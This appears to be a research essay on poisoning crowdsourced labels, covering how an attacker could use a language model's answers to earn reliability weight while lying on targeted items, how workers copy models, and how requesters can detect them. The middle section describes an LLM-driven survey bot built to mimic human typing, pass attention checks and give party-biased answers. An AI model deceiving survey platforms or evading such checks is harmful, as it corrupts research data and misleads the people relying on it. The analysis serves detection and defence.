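A disguised annotator has to give the honest answer on nearly every comparison to earn full trust. In the 2018 attacks by Miao and colleagues, the attacker could read those answers from everyone else's labels. An attacker who can't see those labels can ask a language model to answer an item and treat the reply as a guess at what most people will say.

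Suppose the model's answer matches the consensus on a share a of yes/no items. The attacker submits the model's answers but reverses a share c of them. The unreversed answers match the consensus with probability a. The reversed ones match it only where the model was wrong, with probability 1 − a. The aggregator therefore measures an agreement of

(1 − c)a + c(1 − a).

If a is 0.85 and c is 0.05, the agreement is 81.5%. The model's own errors lower the account's agreement by 15 percentage points, and the lies lower it by only another 3.5.

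The formula assumes that the lies don't change any accepted answers and that the model predicts the targets as well as other items. If the targets are close calls, where the model matches the consensus only 60% of the time, the lies lower the attacker's score by just one point.

### Would the account stand out?

Whether 81.5% looks suspicious depends on how often honest annotators match the consensus. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a model judged whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The model agreed with an individual annotator on 86.7% of verdicts, and two annotators agreed on 88.9%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Two people agreed 56.0% of the time, while the model matched the majority's choice in 72.0% of cases.

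That last comparison favors the model, because a majority is easier to predict than one person. If people err independently and each matches the consensus with probability h, two of them agree with probability h² + (1 − h)². Solving for h gives 94% for the broken rules and 67% for the arguments. The table converts the model's agreement on the rules the same way, and for the arguments it treats the majority as the consensus. The last two rows use log-odds weights.

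| | Broken rules | Persuasive arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Honest annotator matches the consensus | 94% | 67% |
| Model matches the consensus | 92% | 72% |
| Model with 5% of its answers reversed | 87% | 70% |
| Honest votes this account can cancel | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Honest votes an account with 95% agreement can cancel | 1.1 | 4.1 |

An attacker who knew the consensus and lied on 5% of the items would be in the last row. An attacker using a language model could pass for an ordinary annotator on either task, but would gain little extra weight on the arguments and none on the rules.

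The 2018 attackers also knew how close the vote was on every item they could see. A language model gives only a rough estimate of this. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the correlation between the model's choice and the share of people who preferred an argument was 0.49. The model tended to be more accurate on pairs where people agreed more strongly, but the correlation between accuracy and agreement was only 0.30.

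### Which answers can models predict?

Models do well on some other tasks where people often disagree. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) had GPT-4.1 and two graduate students rate 100 responses on a five-point scale. The model gave exactly the same rating as one student on 80% of responses and as the other on 62%, while the two students matched each other on 56%. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three models and three people rated how 200 texts framed political issues. The models' median rating had a correlation of 0.85 with the people's median rating, and the average correlation between pairs of people was 0.77.

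Accuracy varies more when models predict which chatbot response a person will prefer. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on comparisons for which a person had picked a clear winner. The better model predicted the winner 87.5% of the time on mathematics and 73.9% on coding. The other was right 70.8% of the time on mathematics and 57.3% on coding. If an attacker used the weaker model and reversed 5% of its answers, the labels would match only 56.6% of the coding choices, so they would get very little weight.

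Models can also do badly on expert work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared research plans, and Claude-4-Sonnet matched their majority choice 50.0% of the time. At a = 0.5, the formula gives 50% for every value of c, and an account with 50% agreement has no weight. A majority vote of three models did better, at 69.2%, with an uncertainty of 9.4 points.

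*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, covering 18 models and 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. Its test repeatedly draws several human labels per item, swaps one for the model's label, and recalculates the agreement among the labels, corrected for chance. By default, a model passes if the test can rule out that the swap increases disagreement by more than 10%. Models passed in 71 (35%) of the 201 combinations of model and data set, and in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompting method.

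How well a model predicted labels depended most on the task, so an attacker can't assume that a model which predicts one set of labels will predict another. An attacker also needs human labels to pick the best prompting method, and an outsider may not have them.

### Workers who only want to save effort

Most people who let a model do their work are not trying to corrupt any particular item, so their c in the formula is zero. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) describes them as participants trying to earn a few dollars by having an agent answer for them.

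Some crowd workers were using language models soon after ChatGPT appeared. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated a summarisation job on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33% to 46% of workers used a model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to copy and paste cut that share by about half.

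Newer estimates vary enormously:

- *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 participants on the Prolific platform between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text that they probably hadn't typed themselves, despite measures to deter this.
- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave participants on seven platforms five tests for AI agents. The share who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, it was 2.4%.
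- A study funded by Prolific found likely AI responses in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 surveys from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 surveys from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

The last two studies counted different things. The five tests can also catch people who paste in text, while the Prolific study looked for automated respondents among participants with high approval ratings. Its lead author thought the flagged surveys probably came from older scripted bots, because the answers were poor and chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

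All these figures come from surveys or writing tasks. They don't measure how many annotators use a model to choose the better of two responses. That choice takes only a click and leaves little evidence that a model was used.

Workers who merely copy a model can still do damage, because their errors coincide. Suppose five workers label each yes/no item and each is right 80% of the time. If they err independently, majority voting is wrong on 5.8% of the items. If three of them copy the same model, they always form the majority, and the error rate rises to 20%. An aggregator that measures reliability by agreement with the majority would give the three copiers perfect records.

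The copiers also help an attacker who uses the same model. If their votes always decide the consensus, a becomes 1, and the attacker who reverses 5% of the answers gets a measured agreement of 95% instead of 81.5%.

### A survey respondent with instructions to lie

The automated respondent built for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) comes closer to a camouflaged attacker. One part of the program reads the survey and enters the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The other part uses OpenAI's o4-mini to choose answers that fit an assigned age, income, education and political party and are consistent with its earlier answers.

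Westwood gave a language model 20 attention checks, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of the tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

He then told the model to favour one party. When he asked about the 2028 presidential election, the share of responses for the Republican candidate rose from 38.3% to 97.3% under the pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1.0% under the pro-Democratic one. The party membership it reported hardly changed. Like a camouflaged worker, the model gave false answers to the targeted questions and kept the rest of its profile intact.

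But the experiment did not use reliability weights, and an opinion poll has no correct answers from which to calculate them. Westwood estimated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed the leader in each of seven national polls, which averaged 1,599 people. So few could have done this because the race was close and each false respondent counted as one person.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing isolated checks does not show that an agent can survive on a managed platform. The agent would also have to build a credible account history while the platform monitored its devices and its behaviour across many surveys. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The objection matters for camouflage because an attacker needs a long record to earn a high weight.

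Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tested several agents on their own survey. Their tests detected all six agents that outside experts had built without knowing the tests. A seventh expert, who knew the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that passed every test it attempted. This agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while people took 8.2 minutes and were paid $1. Running it for the fee would lose $5.23 per survey, but someone who wanted a false result might accept that loss.

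### Using a model to check the workers

A requester can run a model too and treat it as an extra annotator with no connection to the crowd. The requester can first use the test by Omar and colleagues to check whether the model is good enough for the task.

Suppose a job has 10,000 items, the model correctly predicts honest annotators' answer on 85% of them, and an attacker has changed the accepted answers to five. The model's predictions will differ from about 1,500 of the accepted answers, including about four of the five false ones. An expert would have to check 15% of the job to find those four, but 1,500 random checks would probably find only one or none.

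The model can also expose workers who agree with it too often. If honest annotators match the model on 80% of items, each has only about a 0.2% chance of matching it on 91 or more items out of 100. An attacker who copies that model and reverses 5% of its answers has a 97% chance. However, the attacker may use a different model. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), GPT-5.4 matched Qwen3.5's judgements of generated text only 73.4% of the time. An account that copied one of them and reversed 5% of the answers would match the other on about 71% of items, which is less than the honest annotators' 80%, so this check would not expose it.

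*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score that measures what a worker's labels add to a model's. It compares workers only on items to which the model gave the same label. A worker gains points for agreeing with another worker on the same item and loses points when their answer to one item matches the other worker's answer to a different item.

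For example, suppose honest annotators choose A on 80% of the items that the model labels A. Two honest annotators notice some of the same exceptions, so they agree 78% of the time on the same item but only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) on different items. Their score is the difference, 0.10. A copier, who answers A on all of these items, agrees with an honest annotator 80% of the time whether the items are the same or different, and so scores zero.

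Zhang, Pang and colleagues added simulated cheaters to a preference data set. Some copied GPT-4, some guessed, and some usually gave the most common label. The new score ranked an honest annotator above a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 68% for reliability estimates from Dawid-Skene. In that test, the requester and the copiers both used GPT-4. When their models differed, a copier's labels often still contained information about the human labels, which makes copying harder to detect.

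### Labels without any text

Detectors for AI-written text are of little use when the annotator only chooses between two responses. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained such detectors to tell human judgements from model judgements, given four judgements at a time. One standard detector had an F1 score of 98.1% on HelpSteer2, where annotators score several qualities of each response, but only 50.9% on the single preferences in HelpSteer3.

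Their own detector also uses the responses, since models tend to favour features such as length and fluent writing. On HelpSteer3, its F1 score was 63.9% with one label and 85.0% with sixteen. A requester could therefore use it to decide which annotators to examine, but not to reject individual labels.

High success rates in tests can also mislead when few workers cheat. Prolific reports that its check on written answers has a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7%, meaning that 98.7% of the people it flagged in tests had used AI. If only 1% of a crowd used AI and the check caught all of them, its precision would fall to 63% at the same false-positive rate.

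### Questions that models get wrong

Requesters can also write gold questions on which experts and models are known to disagree. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, models were much stricter than experts in judging whether research plans met requirements. The models agreed with only 22% to 49% of the experts' judgments that a plan met a requirement, but with 89% to 98% of their judgments that it did not.

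Suppose a requester finds five questions of this kind, which honest annotators answer correctly 80% of the time and annotators who copy a model's answers get right 10% of the time. If passing requires at least three correct answers, 94% of honest annotators would pass, compared with about 1% of copiers.

The requester would need to keep replacing these questions as models improve. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured models' agreement with the majority of human votes using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 scored 0.48, and GPT-5.5, released after the first experiments, scored 0.59. Experts' agreement with one another averaged 0.72.

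### The attack nobody seems to have tried

No published experiment appears to have tested an attacker who uses a language model to guess other annotators' answers and lies only on chosen items, against an aggregator that weights workers by reliability. Westwood's respondent lied selectively, but its reliability was not scored. Zhang, Pang and colleagues simulated cheaters who were scored for reliability but did not target particular items.

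The score from the second study should be effective against an attacker who relies on the requester's own model. In the example above, copying the model's answers scores zero, and reversing a few of them makes the score slightly negative. But an attacker who labels most items by hand and reverses a random 5% would score 0.09, close to an honest annotator's 0.10. Zhang, Pang and colleagues say that detecting workers who decide to cheat after forming an honest opinion may require substantial checking against known answers.
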